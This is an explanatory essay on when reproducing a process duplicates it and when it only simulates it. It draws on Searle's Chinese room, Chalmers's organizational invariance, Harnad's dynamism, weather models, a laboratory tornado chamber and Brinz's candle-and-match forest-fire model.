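# When reproducing a process duplicates it and when it only simulates it

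## The distinction and three criteria for it

Simulations and duplicates both reproduce a process, but in different senses. A computer can model a rainstorm from start to finish without making anything wet. An artificial heart has no muscle or living cells, yet it pumps real blood and keeps a patient alive. Most people would say that the computer only models rain, while the artificial heart really pumps. Neither artificial materials nor accuracy can explain this difference, since both machines are artificial and a weather model may follow its storm more closely than an artificial heart follows the beat of a natural one.

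The target is the process or system that someone sets out to reproduce. A simulation is a process whose states map onto those of a model of the target, as patterns in a computer's memory map onto the pressures and wind speeds in a model of a storm. A duplicate is a system in which the target process itself occurs again, whatever that system is made of. Many duplicates also fit the definition of a simulation, so by convention "simulation" on its own means one that is not a duplicate.

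The hard cases involve the nervous system. Silicon neurons, for example, are electronic circuits whose voltages and currents follow the electrical behavior of a nerve cell. Whether such a circuit is a duplication, like the artificial heart, or only a simulation, like the weather model, depends on what distinguishes those two examples.

### Searle's distinction

The philosopher John Searle made the contrast between simulating and duplicating prominent in philosophy. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He did not object to using programs to test ideas about the mind. His main argument is the Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to one another. His written answers pass for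 a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Since the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

On this view, a program can therefore simulate a mind, but making a mind requires duplicating the causal powers of the brain, meaning what the brain can bring about through its physics and chemistry. Searle separates simulation from duplication because the same program can run on almost anything. His examples include water pipes and a computer, described by Joseph Weizenbaum, made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. The formal steps of a program have by themselves only the power to produce the next formal step. Any other powers the machine has belong to its hardware, and different hardware could run the same program without them.

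Searle also appealed to common sense. Nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighborhood or simulated lactation to yield milk, so he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a BBC radio lecture, Searle (1984) said that "no simulation by itself ever constitutes duplication."

Searle's distinction is compatible with machines thinking. He regarded brains as machines, and he wrote in 1980 that "if you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." He considered it an empirical question whether some other chemistry could produce a mind, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. In an interview with Almond (2009), he himself compared brains with hearts. People know that a heart that pumps blood can be made from materials other than living tissue, and he saw no logical obstacle to making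 a brain that causes consciousness from such materials. But nobody yet knows how the brain causes consciousness, so nobody knows which materials would work. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) interprets him the same way and keeps his distinction, using the terms "simulation" and "instantiation".

The examples of storms and fires show that a simulation need not be a duplicate, but they don't show that a simulation of a mind never is one. That stronger claim has to rest on the Chinese room, or on some account of what the simulation lacks. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that calling a system a simulation does not by itself settle whether it has what consciousness depends on, and that the objector has to name the missing structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* raises another difficulty by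 asking whether people with artificial limbs walk or simulate walking. If walking is a high-level matter of how a body gets about, then anything that gets about in that way walks. The philosopher David Chalmers extends this reasoning to every property that depends only on a system's organization.

Another problem is that Searle did not list the "causal powers" that matter or say how to identify them. A brain has many, including the ability to weigh down a scale.

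### Three criteria

Under the causal-powers criterion, a reproduction is a duplicate if it can bring about the same effects as the target. A gas stove and an electric stove can both boil an egg, but a cooking video cannot, however realistic it is. This criterion is the closest to Searle's own words, and it has the same problem as his account. A fire hose can drench a pedestrian as thoroughly as a rainstorm can without being a storm, so anyone applying the criterion must specify which effects count.

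A reproduction meets the physical-quantities criterion if the same kinds of measurable quantity, such as heat, pressure or voltage, vary inside it as inside the target. A cup of tea left on a table is a fair small-scale copy of a cooling bath because temperature falls in both. A phone displaying a graph of the bath's temperature fails the criterion because the brightness of some pixels changes but nothing relevant cools. Taken alone, the criterion seems too permissive, since an oven heating up would count as reproducing a child's fever just because temperature rises in both.

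The governing-equations criterion drops the demand for the same quantities and requires the same law of change. A reproduction passes if its own quantities, of whatever kind, obey the same equations as the target's. The equations in question are mostly differential equations. A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity is changing at each moment, in terms of the values that things have at that moment. Money in a savings account with continuous interest is a simple case:

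dx/dt = rx

Here x is the balance, dx/dt is its growth rate, and r is the interest rate. The more money there is, the faster it grows. A colony of bacteria with plenty of food grows by the same equation, with x as the number of cells and r as the rate of division. The account and the colony have no physical quantity in common, and only the bacteria can cause an infection. But the same solution can be used to calculate how either will grow.

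Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, holds that a simulation shares its target's mathematics, while a duplicate must also share the relevant quantities and causal processes. Someone who thinks only organization matters for the mind has more reason to be satisfied with shared equations. The two views disagree most about devices that obey the target's equations but use different quantities, and such devices are nearly always analog.

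### Analog and digital devices

An analog device contains a physical quantity that rises and falls with the quantity it represents. In a mercury thermometer, the column lengthens as the room warms, and half the rise in temperature produces half the rise in the column. A digital device instead encodes the number as a pattern of parts that are each in one of two states, so no physical quantity in it need grow in proportion to the number. For example, four memory cells can hold seven as 0111 and eight as 1000. Going from seven to eight switches all four cells, three of them from 1 to 0, while going from eight to nine switches only the last cell.

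Digital computers still handle differential equations well by taking small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that explores the approximate behavior of a mathematical model step by step. For the savings account, with 1,000 dollars at 3 percent, a program with one-year steps adds 30 dollars in the first year and 3 percent of 1,030 in the second, reaching 1,060.90. The exact solution is 1,061.84, and shorter steps bring the program's result as close to it as desired. A weather model works the same way, with far more equations and a great many points in the air.

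Whether a program meets the governing-equations criterion depends on how strictly we read the word "own". The numbers that the program computes approximately follow the equation of growth, but the voltages in the memory cells jump between two levels according to the code. Brinz makes the same observation about artificial neural networks, where an ordinary computer typically spreads each value over 32 cells and none of their voltages rises in proportion to the value. On a strict reading, a program that solves an equation therefore fails the criterion, while an analog circuit with a voltage that really grows at the rate rx passes. A looser reading, which counts a coded number as one of the computer's own quantities, would let in every accurate simulation, so the criterion would no longer distinguish duplicating a process from simulating it.

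### How a neuron works

A neuron, or nerve cell, contains salty fluid and is surrounded by it. A thin, fatty membrane separates the two fluids, and ions (electrically charged atoms) cannot cross it unaided. Molecular pumps in the membrane keep sodium scarce and potassium plentiful inside the cell. Ion channels, proteins with a pore through the middle, let particular ions through when open. The resulting uneven distribution of charge creates a voltage across the membrane, called the membrane potential. In a resting neuron it is about −70 millivolts, with the inside negative.

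Signals from other cells push the potential up or down. If it rises past a threshold, roughly 15 millivolts above rest in many cells, sodium channels that respond to voltage begin to open. Sodium rushes in and raises the potential further, which opens more sodium channels. Within about a millisecond the potential rises above zero. Then the sodium channels shut, potassium flows out through its own channels, and the potential falls back. This pulse, called the spike, travels along the cell's fiber to the synapses, the junctions with other cells. At a typical synapse the spike triggers the release of a chemical, a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and opens or closes channels in the next cell. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use, and much of learning depends on these changes.

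A differential equation can capture a good part of this. Brinz discusses one from a large brain model that the neuroscientists Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman published in 2008. With R for the resting potential and T for the threshold, it reads:

C dv/dt = k(v − R)(v − T) − u + I

The membrane potential is v. C is the membrane's capacitance, its ability to store charge, and I is the incoming current from synapses and the cell's branches. The constant k sets how strongly the potential reacts. The variable u, which has its own equation, represents slower currents that mostly pull the potential back down. If I and u are zero, the two brackets determine whether v rises or falls. When v is between R and T, the first bracket is positive and the second negative, so v falls back to rest. When v is above T, both are positive and v climbs ever faster. This climb is the spike, and a separate rule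 stops it at its peak and resets v.

The full model has a million such neurons and half a billion synapses, described by more than two billion equations. Izhikevich and Edelman ran it on a cluster of 60 processors. That was a simulation by anyone's standard, since no part of the cluster had a membrane potential. An analog circuit can come closer, because it can have a literal capacitance, voltage and current, with a capacitor in place of the cell's membrane. It normally has no sodium, channels or neurotransmitter, but the equation above doesn't include sodium either.

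### Questions to put to a case

Four questions bring out where the criteria agree and where they part:

1. Which equations hold of both systems, and do the reproduction's own quantities obey them?
2. Which physical quantities vary in both?
3. Which effects can both bring about, and at what grain?
4. What do people ordinarily judge?

Grain is the level of detail at which systems are compared, such as organ, cell or molecule. Two systems can match at one grain and differ at the next finer one, so a claim that they have "the same powers" is incomplete unless the grain is specified. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) trace much of the dispute about consciousness in AI to grain, because theorists who agree on what a system does may still disagree about which grain of description is critical.

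An electric candle with a flickering bulb illustrates the criteria. A chip times the flicker, so the equations of combustion do not govern it. Its brightness varies as a wax candle's does, but no part of it gets as hot as a flame. Both candles can light a dinner table, but only the wax one can light another candle. People reasonably say that the electric candle gives real light but does not really burn. It duplicates the process of giving light and at best simulates burning, so the question of whether it is a duplicate has no answer until someone specifies the process.

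Ordinary judgment is on the list because the criteria have to be tested against something. People are sure about storms and hearts, so a criterion that gets those cases wrong needs a strong defense. They have hardly any settled opinions about silicon neurons, so it makes sense to try the criteria on familiar cases first. These judgments can still be wrong. People may call a device a real pump partly because it is useful to them, and if a criterion does well on other cases, it could be reasonable to follow it over ordinary judgment in a doubtful one.

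Confusing duplicating pumping with making a heart can lead to wrong answers, particularly to the fourth question. Hearts form a natural kind, which means they share enough that we can expect what we learn from some to hold for others. A doctor who has seen a lack of oxygen damage one patient's heart muscle can expect the same in the next patient's heart, but not in a device made of metal and ceramic. Brinz therefore counts total artificial hearts as duplicates but denies that they belong to the natural kind "heart". Similarly, a silicon neuron might duplicate spiking without being a neuron. Kanai and Ma use "duplicate" more strictly, for something that also reproduces the target's relevant physical constitution at the level of description in question. By their definition, an artificial heart could be a duplicate at a level that includes only chambers, valves and flow, but not at one that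 includes muscle cells.

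## Simulated storms

Philosophers most often use storms as their example of a simulation that nobody would confuse with the real thing. The comparison is useful only if the reader has some idea of what happens inside the computer and what a small but real storm would be like.

### Inside a weather model

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere over a region into boxes stacked side by side and on top of one another. For each box, the computer stores numbers for the pressure, temperature, moisture and wind. The program calculates what those numbers should be a few seconds later, replaces the old ones, and repeats this until it reaches the end of the forecast. The starting values come from measurements. NASA's *Creating Digital Hurricanes* describes how a team at the Goddard Space Flight Center works millions of atmospheric observations into such models.

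The laws of moving air are differential equations that hold at every point and every instant. Since no computer can handle infinitely many points, programmers discretize the equations, which means that they replace each rate of change with a difference between stored numbers. *Simulating Severe Weather*, an article on storm models, gives the example of wind carrying warm or cold air from place to place. On a flat surface this follows the equation:

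∂T/∂t = −u ∂T/∂x − v ∂T/∂y

T is the temperature, u is the wind's speed toward the east, and v is its speed toward the north. ∂T/∂x is the rate at which the temperature rises toward the east. Suppose the boxes are 1,000 meters apart, the wind blows from the west at 10 meters per second, and a box at 20 degrees has a western neighbor at 18 degrees. The temperature rises toward the east by 2 degrees per 1,000 meters, so the box cools at 10 × 2/1,000, or 0.02 degrees per second. With a time step of ten seconds, the program subtracts 0.2 and stores 19.8. A full model adds terms for pressure, friction, condensation and the earth's rotation.

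These small sums can add up to a storm with its own history. *Steering a (virtual) hurricane*, from UCAR, a consortium of American universities that study the atmosphere, describes a model in which researchers grow an idealized hurricane, place it on a realistic map, and set the background winds so that it comes ashore where they want. The hurricane still interacts with its surroundings as it develops.

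Each number in the simulation is physically a pattern of electric charge. The central pressure of Hurricane Katrina fell to 902 millibars in 2005, which in plain binary is 1110000110. Weather models use a more elaborate code based on the same principle. In the computer's main memory, each digit is the presence or absence of charge on a microscopic capacitor. Circuits copy the pattern to the processor, which calculates the new value and sends it back. If the pressure rises to 903, the last digit changes and one capacitor gains charge, but nothing in the machine exerts any more pressure on its surroundings.

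The computer doesn't reproduce the storm's wind either. It stores a wind of 60 meters per second in as many capacitors as a wind of 6, charged to the same two levels. Electrons move through the chips, but they follow the wiring, not the simulated wind. The boxes of simulated air are also arranged differently in memory than in the atmosphere. If a program stores a 1,000 by 1,000 grid row by row, the number for a box's eastern neighbor comes next in memory, while the number for its northern neighbor is 1,000 places away. The chips get hot, but they give off about as much heat when simulating a blizzard as when simulating a heat wave.

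### A vortex in a laboratory

In the early 1970s the meteorologist Neil Ward built a chamber for studying tornadoes at the National Severe Storms Laboratory in Oklahoma. A fan at the top draws air up through a wide hole. Replacement air enters around the bottom through a rotating screen, which sets it turning slowly. As this air moves toward the center it turns faster, like a skater who pulls in her arms, and forms a narrow vortex under the hole. The air in the chamber really does rotate, and the pressure in the vortex's core drops.

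The chamber's vortex is hundreds of times smaller than a tornado, so researchers need a reason to expect the two to behave alike. They get it by rewriting the equations without units. If we measure every length as a multiple of a typical length L, every speed as a multiple of a typical speed U, and time in units of L/U, then the equation of motion for air well below the speed of sound becomes, leaving out gravity:

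∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + (1/Re)∇²u, with Re = UL/ν

Here u is the velocity of the air in all three directions, p is its pressure, and ∇ stands for rates of change from place to place. The left side is the acceleration of a bit of air. The right side contains the push from differences in pressure and the drag from viscosity, or internal friction, which ν measures. The size and speed of the flow now appear only in Re, the Reynolds number. Two flows with the same Reynolds number, container shape and pattern of incoming air therefore have the same solution, apart from scale.

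In a chamber like Ward's, the swirl ratio is the speed at which incoming air circles the edge of the updraft divided by the average speed at which air rises through it. When the ratio is low, the vortex is a single rising column. At higher values, air starts to sink down the middle, and at higher values still, the vortex breaks up into several smaller ones that circle a common center, as some real tornadoes do.

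Experimenters can match a tornado's swirl ratio by adjusting the screen, but they can't match its Reynolds number. Air has a kinematic viscosity (ν) of about 0.000015 square meters per second. A chamber one meter across with air moving at 5 meters per second therefore has a Reynolds number of about 330,000, whereas a tornado 200 meters across with winds of 60 meters per second has one of about 800 million. To match the tornado, the air in the chamber would have to move at 12,000 meters per second, many times the speed of sound. Once the flow is turbulent, however, its overall shape depends mainly on the swirl ratio and only weakly on the Reynolds number. The match is therefore good at the scale of the whole vortex but poorer for the smallest eddies and the thin layer of air next to the ground.

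It also matters which process the chamber is supposed to reproduce. A fan replaces the warm, rising air of a thunderstorm, so the chamber contains a vortex but no thunderstorm. The chamber is even less like a hurricane, which UCAR says needs plenty of warm, moist air and draws energy from the sea as water evaporates.

### From storms to minds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the example of a simulated hurricane in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978), two years before Searle's paper. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a hurricane to get them wet, so a skeptic may ask why a simulation of pain should hurt. Dennett defended the claim in his title with a different argument, that the ordinary concept of pain has conflicting requirements, so nothing anyone builds could meet them all. He also thought it shortsighted to rely on intuitions about pain to dismiss a robot built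 according to a good theory of it.

Searle drew a much firmer conclusion from his examples of fires and rainstorms. He wrote that to simulate anything, a computer needs only the right inputs and outputs and a program that turns one into the other. That applies to love and pain as much as to the weather, so he thought it was the same mistake in every case to take the simulation for the real thing. He also considered the reply that minds differ from storms because minds, like computers, process information. He answered that if "processing information" includes understanding what the information means, computers don't do it. If it only means transforming inputs into outputs, stomachs and hurricanes do it too, so it doesn't distinguish minds from storms.

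The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad points out in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012) that a computational furnace can heat a simulated house but not a real one, and that the planets in a computer model of the solar system neither move nor attract each other. He also offers an explanation for why people make an exception for minds. Anyone can observe that the model planets are not moving, but only the one who thinks and feels can observe the thinking and feeling, so nobody outside would notice if a computer lacked them.

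Some versions of the argument include a theory of what the simulation lacks. *Consciousness* (2014), a paper on integrated information theory, compares consciousness to mass. According to this theory, consciousness is a system's power, as a single whole, to constrain its own past and future states. A simulated giant star does not bend space-time around the computer, because the computer doesn't have the star's mass. Similarly, the paper argues, a simulated brain does not have a real brain's causal power over itself. This argument is better than a bare appeal to storms because it specifies what is missing, but it depends on the theory being right.

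*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) compares a perfect simulation of a rainstorm, which never becomes damp, with a complete physical explanation of the brain, which it argues would never explain why pain feels like anything. But an explanation doesn't need to have the property it explains. An explanation of rain can be complete without being damp, so the simulation's dryness is no evidence that physics leaves anything out. The paper makes a stronger point when it distinguishes a physical replica of a whirlpool from a program that updates variables labeled "pressure" and "velocity field."

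### The simulation fallacy

A simulation that lacks its target's wetness or heat can still share other properties with it. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a small weather model using a printout that gave one value as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The second run followed the first for a while, then diverged until the two forecasts had nothing in common. Real weather is sensitive to tiny differences in the same way. Lorenz's program had this sensitivity itself and did not only represent it, since a small change in the machine's state altered everything it did later.

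The philosopher Jack Copeland has examined the logic of the inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he grants Searle that this form of argument is invalid:

1. X simulates Y.
2. Y has property P.
3. Therefore X has property P.

But swapping the conclusion with the second premise, and denying both, gives an argument that is valid only if the original is:

1. X simulates Y.
2. X does not have property P.
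3. Therefore Y does not have property P.

A weather model is not wet, but it does not follow that storms are dry. Copeland calls the mistake of inferring that a thing lacks a property because its simulation lacks it the simulation fallacy, and he argues that Searle commits it himself.

Some people thought that artificial neural networks might escape the Chinese room argument. In reply, Searle imagined a gym full of people who speak only English and who play the parts of a network's units and connections. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland suggests that they could hand one another green tokens for signals that excite a unit and red ones for signals that inhibit it. He finds two inferences in Searle's argument. The first is that the gym as a whole doesn't understand Chinese, since no single player does. This doesn't follow, just as a company may sell goods abroad even if its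 cleaner never has. The second is that the network doesn't understand Chinese, since the gym that simulates it doesn't. This inference is the simulation fallacy, and it fails even if the gym understands nothing.

Copeland is criticizing an argument here, and he doesn't claim that either the gym or the network understands Chinese. He also makes an exception for computations, because an exact simulation of a computation is itself that computation. This is why a simulated calculator gives real answers. If understanding Chinese were a computation, a sufficiently exact simulation of something that understands Chinese would understand it too. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is a computation.

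Grinnell College's *Another Objection to the Turing Test* reports that Copeland distinguishes two senses of "simulation." A simulation can lack essential features of the original, like a cardboard stage sword. It can also be a duplicate, exactly like the original but made in an unusual way, like a diamond grown in a laboratory. The phrase "simulated mind" could have either meaning.

### Chalmers's principle

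In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) gives a general rule for telling which properties survive simulation. The rule starts from a system's causal topology, which is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, regardless of what they are made of or the physical means by which they affect one another. Two telephone exchanges share a causal topology if the same connections depend on the same switches, even if one uses levers and the other uses electric current.

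A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves causal topology. According to Chalmers, these changes include moving the system, stretching it, replacing a small part with another that does the same local job, and replacing the links between parts with others that keep the same pattern of dependence. Most properties don't survive all of these changes. An airplane parked on the ground keeps its causal topology but no longer flies. A digestive system gradually replaced with metal parts that interact in the same pattern would at some point no longer break down food or extract energy from it. A tube of toothpaste is no longer a tube of toothpaste if its contents are replaced with peanut butter.

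The rule matters for computers because a running program can share the causal topology of its target. For this, Chalmers requires that the parts of the model correspond to separate parts of the machine, and that each state reliably cause the right next state, even in situations that never come up. A wall fails this test, even if someone claims to match patterns in its molecules to the target's states. A computer running a weather model can pass it. The number for each box of air has its own place in memory, and if an engineer altered one number, those for the neighboring boxes would change at the next step as the model requires. The influence travels through a processor instead of air, but replacing one kind of causal link with another is a permitted change.

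According to Chalmers, a model replicates its target's organizational invariants, the properties that depend on how the parts affect one another and not on what they are, and only simulates the rest. Being a hurricane is not an invariant, because a hurricane has to involve wind and air. Sensitivity to small changes, as in Lorenz's model, plausibly is one. Chalmers's main claim is that most mental properties are invariants too. He argues that a state is a belief because of the part it plays among other states, and he treats learning and perception the same way. He makes an exception for properties that depend partly on the outside world, such as knowledge, which requires a belief to be true. For conscious experience, he relies on an argument about replacing neurons one at a time with silicon chips.

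A system has a causal topology at every level of detail, and Chalmers asks for a level fine enough to determine behavior, which in the brain is probably that of neurons or something coarser. A weather model with boxes a kilometer wide has nothing corresponding to single raindrops. Programs run in steps, while air and perhaps brains change continuously, but Chalmers replies that a program can approximate a continuous process as closely as anyone likes. Tiny errors may still grow, as they do in a forecast, but brains are noisy, so the program would do something the brain could have done if the noise had been slightly different. Similarly, a forecast that misses a hurricane's actual track may still give a track that a hurricane could take.

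### Harnad's reply

Harnad accepts that almost anything can be modeled on a computer, and that a good model can fully explain how its target works. He denies that this gives the computer the target's causal structure in the relevant sense. A computer simulating the solar system has its own causal structure, and its hardware obeys different differential equations from those that govern planets. The model mirrors the solar system only formally, in that people can systematically interpret its symbols as standing for planets. The equation x² + y² = r² captures the shape of a circle in the same way, without being round. *Appearance and Reality* likewise defines a computational simulation by its users' ability to interpret its symbols as properties of a real object.

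But interpretation can't fully explain the difference, because the numbers in a weather model physically depend on one another whether or not anyone reads them. This kind of dependence doesn't move air. Chalmers and Harnad therefore agree about storms, planets and digestion. They disagree about whether feeling depends on the pattern of causes or on the physical way in which the causes work, and we can't learn that from storms or furnaces. Chalmers argues that it depends on the pattern. Harnad answers that Chalmers's argument assumes behavior stays the same, so a loss of feeling as great as the difference between day and night could still go undetected.

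Harnad's alternative, which he calls dynamism, holds that some physical dynamics may be essential to feeling. These need not be the dynamics of living brains, so an artificial system could have them. He presents this only as a possibility that Chalmers has not ruled out. If it is right, feeling would depend on "conformity with the right differential equations rather than the right computer program." A digital simulation would then lack feeling, but an analog circuit might have it, provided that following the equations is enough. Harnad's other examples suggest that he requires more than this. He objects that the model planets lack motion and gravity, and a circuit whose voltages followed the equations of planetary orbits would lack them too.

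### Rain inside the simulation

Another reply to the storm argument is that the wetness would be inside the simulation, where, if the simulation were rich enough, simulated rain could soak simulated people. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) similarly describes such wetness as only simulated relative to observers outside. Kanai and Ma say that simulated water could make a virtual body float or sink, dissolve virtual salt, and register as cooling. On this view, it doesn't matter that the computer stays dry, and we have to say which set of causes and effects we are asking about.

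Kanai and Ma put a third category, realization, between simulation and duplication. On their view, a system realizes consciousness if its own internal structure has the organization that consciousness depends on, even if it reproduces none of the brain's biology. So they don't count every simulation of a brain as conscious, but they also don't require a duplicate in their strict sense.

The appeal to inhabitants is circular as an argument that simulated minds are real. Simulated rain feels wet to simulated people only if those people feel anything, which is the point in dispute. Harnad would say that the simulated furnace doesn't get hot, so the simulated house doesn't get warm. But the appeal does weaken the argument that simulated minds are not real. Rain acts on roofs and streets, so if the streets stay dry there was no rain. A feeling doesn't have to act on anything outside the system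 that has it, so finding no effects outside the computer is weaker evidence that there is no feeling inside.

### Applying the three criteria

The weather model fails the physical-quantities criterion because moisture and wind do not vary in the computer, and the computer's temperature varies for reasons unrelated to the storm. Like any program that solves an equation, the model fails the governing-equations criterion on the strict reading and passes on the loose one.

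Under the causal-powers criterion, whether a simulated hurricane duplicates a real one depends on which effects count. Like a real hurricane, a simulated one can lead a coastal town to evacuate, if officials believe the forecast. But it does so by informing people, and it cannot lift a roof or flood a street. If only the effects a storm has by moving air and dropping water count, the simulation does not duplicate the storm.

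The vortex in the chamber passes all three tests as a duplicate of a tornado's vortex, at the grain of the whole flow. Its air speed and pressure vary, and its air obeys the same equations of motion. Researchers use the swirl ratio to tell when the solutions should have the same shape. The vortex can also pull smoke into its core and tug at a model house, but it is too weak to flatten a real one, so the effects have to be scaled down along with everything else. As a duplicate of a thunderstorm, it fails all three tests because it lacks the moisture, its air doesn't follow the equations for condensation, and it produces no rain. This seems to match ordinary judgment, since people would readily call it a real whirl of air but would hesitate to call it a storm.

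Because the criteria agree so closely, storms give little reason to prefer one of them. The chamber contains air, so it also has the quantities, the equations and many of the effects, while the computer has none of them except on the loosest readings. The weather model may well share only its causal topology with a storm, at the grain of the boxes, and that is not enough to make it a storm.

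## A forest fire on a chessboard

Unlike storms, fires can show where the three criteria give different results. Brinz describes a model of a forest fire, made of candles on a chessboard, that shares the forest fire's quantities but isn't a duplicate of it. The example illustrates a general definition of duplication, which Brinz offers because philosophers had written a great deal about simulation but had no developed account of duplication.

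Brinz's definition of duplication starts from Searle's phrase "causal powers." If a duplicate needed every causal power of a Chinese speaker's brain, it would have to include her memories and emotions, which nobody needs in order to understand Chinese. Brinz also rejects the requirement that a duplicate belong to the same natural kind as the original, because artificial hearts duplicate hearts without meeting it. A duplicate therefore needs only the causal powers relevant to the phenomenon in question. Scientists already separate relevant from irrelevant factors when they build models, so Brinz defines duplication in terms of models.

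### What a model contains

On this account, a model is a mathematical structure with an interpretation, which specifies both the measurable properties that the variables stand for and the causal processes that make those properties change as the equations describe. For example, physicists can use the equations for a planet's orbit to model the electron in a hydrogen atom. The variables then stand for the electron's position, and electrical attraction replaces gravity, so the result is a different model with the same mathematics.

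Two models can also agree about the variables but differ about the processes. To a first approximation, the classical theory of planetary motion and general relativity give the same equations for a planet's positions. But the classical theory attributes the orbit to a force that pulls on the planet, and general relativity to the bending of space.

A simulation only has to map onto the states of such a model. To duplicate a target relative to a model of it, a system must meet three conditions:

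1. Its measurable properties correspond one to one with the model's states, in a way that preserves their structure.
2. These are the properties that the model's variables stand for.
3. The causal processes named in the model govern how they change.

In short, a duplicate is another system that the same model correctly describes.

### The rules of the fire

Brinz applies the definition to a forest-fire model that the physicists Drossel and Schwabl published in 1992. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each hold a number, with rules that update every number at once according to the cell and its neighbors. Here 0 stands for empty ground, 1 for an unburned tree and 2 for a burning tree. Brinz gives four rules:

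1. A 1 with no 2 next to it stays a 1.
2. A 1 with a 2 next to it becomes a 2.
3. A 2 becomes a 0.
4. A 0 stays a 0.

Suppose that 16 trees stand on a grid of 25 cells, that the tree in the center is on fire, and that only cells with a common side are neighbors. The first three steps go like this:

```
start        step 1       step 2       step 3
1 1 0 1 1    1 1 0 1 1    1 1 0 1 1    1 2 0 1 1
0 1 1 0 1    0 1 2 0 1    0 2 0 0 1    0 0 0 0 1
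1 0 2 1 0    1 0 0 2 0    1 0 0 0 0    1 0 0 0 0
1 1 0 1 1    1 1 0 1 1    1 1 0 2 1    1 1 0 0 2
0 1 0 0 1    0 1 0 0 1    0 1 0 0 1    0 1 0 0 1
```

The fire spreads up and to the right at first, then follows two chains of trees toward opposite corners. The corner trees burn at step 4, and the fire is out at step 5. Nine trees have burned, and the other seven survive because empty ground separates them from the fire.

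On a large grid, the outcome depends mostly on how densely the trees stand. As *Introducing the Physics of Complex Systems through Videogames* (2026) explains, a fire can burn much of the forest only if a connected cluster of trees extends across much of the grid. For trees placed at random on a square grid, such clusters appear when about 59 percent of the cells have trees. Physicists call this density the percolation threshold, and *Phase Transitions in a Forest-Fire Model*, by Clar, Schenk and Schwabl, uses the same figure. Brinz's run has trees on 65 percent of the cells, enough for the fire to travel far.

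So far this is only arithmetic. It becomes a model of a forest fire when someone specifies that the numbers stand for patches of ground with healthy trees, burning trees or no trees, and that the rules hold because burning wood releases heat that ignites nearby wood. The same numbers and rules can also be interpreted as a model of an epidemic. Clar and colleagues note that the physicist Per Bak and his coauthors introduced an earlier version in 1990 as a model of either fires or epidemics. In the epidemic model, healthy people take the place of healthy trees, infected people the place of burning trees, and immune or dead people the place of empty ground.

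### A laptop, candles and matches

When a laptop runs the model, two capacitors in its memory can represent each cell. In Brinz's simplified description, both are discharged for empty ground, only the second is charged for a tree, and only the first is charged for a burning tree. When a tree catches fire, the second capacitor loses its charge and the first gains one. The small grid above needs 50 capacitors, and their states follow the rules exactly. The laptop simulates the fire but doesn't duplicate it, because the capacitors aren't trees, none of them is on fire, and the circuits don't change their states by heating them until they ignite.

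Next, Brinz imagines students who put candles on a large chessboard, light the one in the center, and follow the rules by hand. At each step they light the candles next to a burning one and remove those that have burned. The board now has the properties that the variables stand for, since its candles really are unburned, burning or gone. But the fire spreads only because the students light each candle, and if they went home, it would never reach the next square. The board therefore fails the condition on causal processes and is still only a simulation.

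In the last version, the students place matches close enough together that each burning match ignites its neighbors, then light the one in the center. The matches have the right properties, and heat passing from one to the next produces the changes, so Brinz counts the board as a duplicate of a forest fire relative to this model.

Heat transfer alone doesn't distinguish the matches from the candles, because a student might light a candle by tipping its burning neighbor against it. But nothing physical makes the flame go to every neighboring candle and nowhere else, since the student could just as easily light one in the far corner. The process being modeled must therefore explain the whole pattern of change, not just occur at some point along the way.

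Two of the three criteria don't distinguish the candles from the matches. Heat and light vary on both boards, so both pass the physical-quantities criterion. Both also pass the governing-equations criterion, with the update rules in place of equations. This time even the laptop passes that criterion on the strict reading, because the numbers 0, 1 and 2 are only labels for three states and nothing has to grow in proportion to them.

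The causal-powers criterion can distinguish the two boards only if we apply it to their parts. A burning candle and a burning match can both scorch a finger or set fire to a curtain, but only the match can ignite its neighbor on the board without help. Anyone who counts only effects on the outside world would miss this difference.

Chalmers's notion of causal topology doesn't capture this difference either. If the students are reliable, each candle depends on its neighbors exactly as each match does. Replacing heat with a student's hand preserves causal topology, as does replacing moving air with a processor. The spread of fire is therefore not an organizational invariant, and Brinz's condition on processes requires more than the right pattern of dependence.

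### The same stuff

Philosophers of science had already argued over a similar condition when asking how experiments differ from simulations. *A tale of two methods* (Winsberg, 2009) describes a proposal by Francesco Guala, based on an idea of Herbert Simon's. In an experiment, "the same material causes" are at work in the system the researcher manipulates and in the target, whereas in a simulation the two have only an abstract, formal similarity. On this view, a tank of fluid can be used for an experiment on jets of gas in space, because one fluid flows past another in both cases, but a computer that solves the equations of flow can only be used for a simulation.

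Morgan (2005) defends a similar distinction for economics in *Experiments versus models*. Experimenters who pay volunteers to trade with one another replicate part of the economy, because real people make real decisions. A mathematical model only represents the economy, in a different material. Morgan concludes that we have better grounds for applying an experiment's results to the world than a model's, because the experiment and the world "share the same stuff". She adds that an experiment can confound researchers with a result that no existing theory explains. A model can surprise its builder, but the builder can always trace the result back to what went into the model.

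One difficulty is that any two things have some material in common. In Winsberg's example, an engineer uses a computer to simulate a new silicon device. The computer's processor is also silicon, and some of the same physical causes operate in both, but this is plainly a simulation, since it would run just as well on a gallium arsenide processor. Brinz's definition correctly classes it as a simulation. The model's variables might stand for the voltages at various points in the device, but the processor only stores these as coded numbers, so its own voltages don't follow them.

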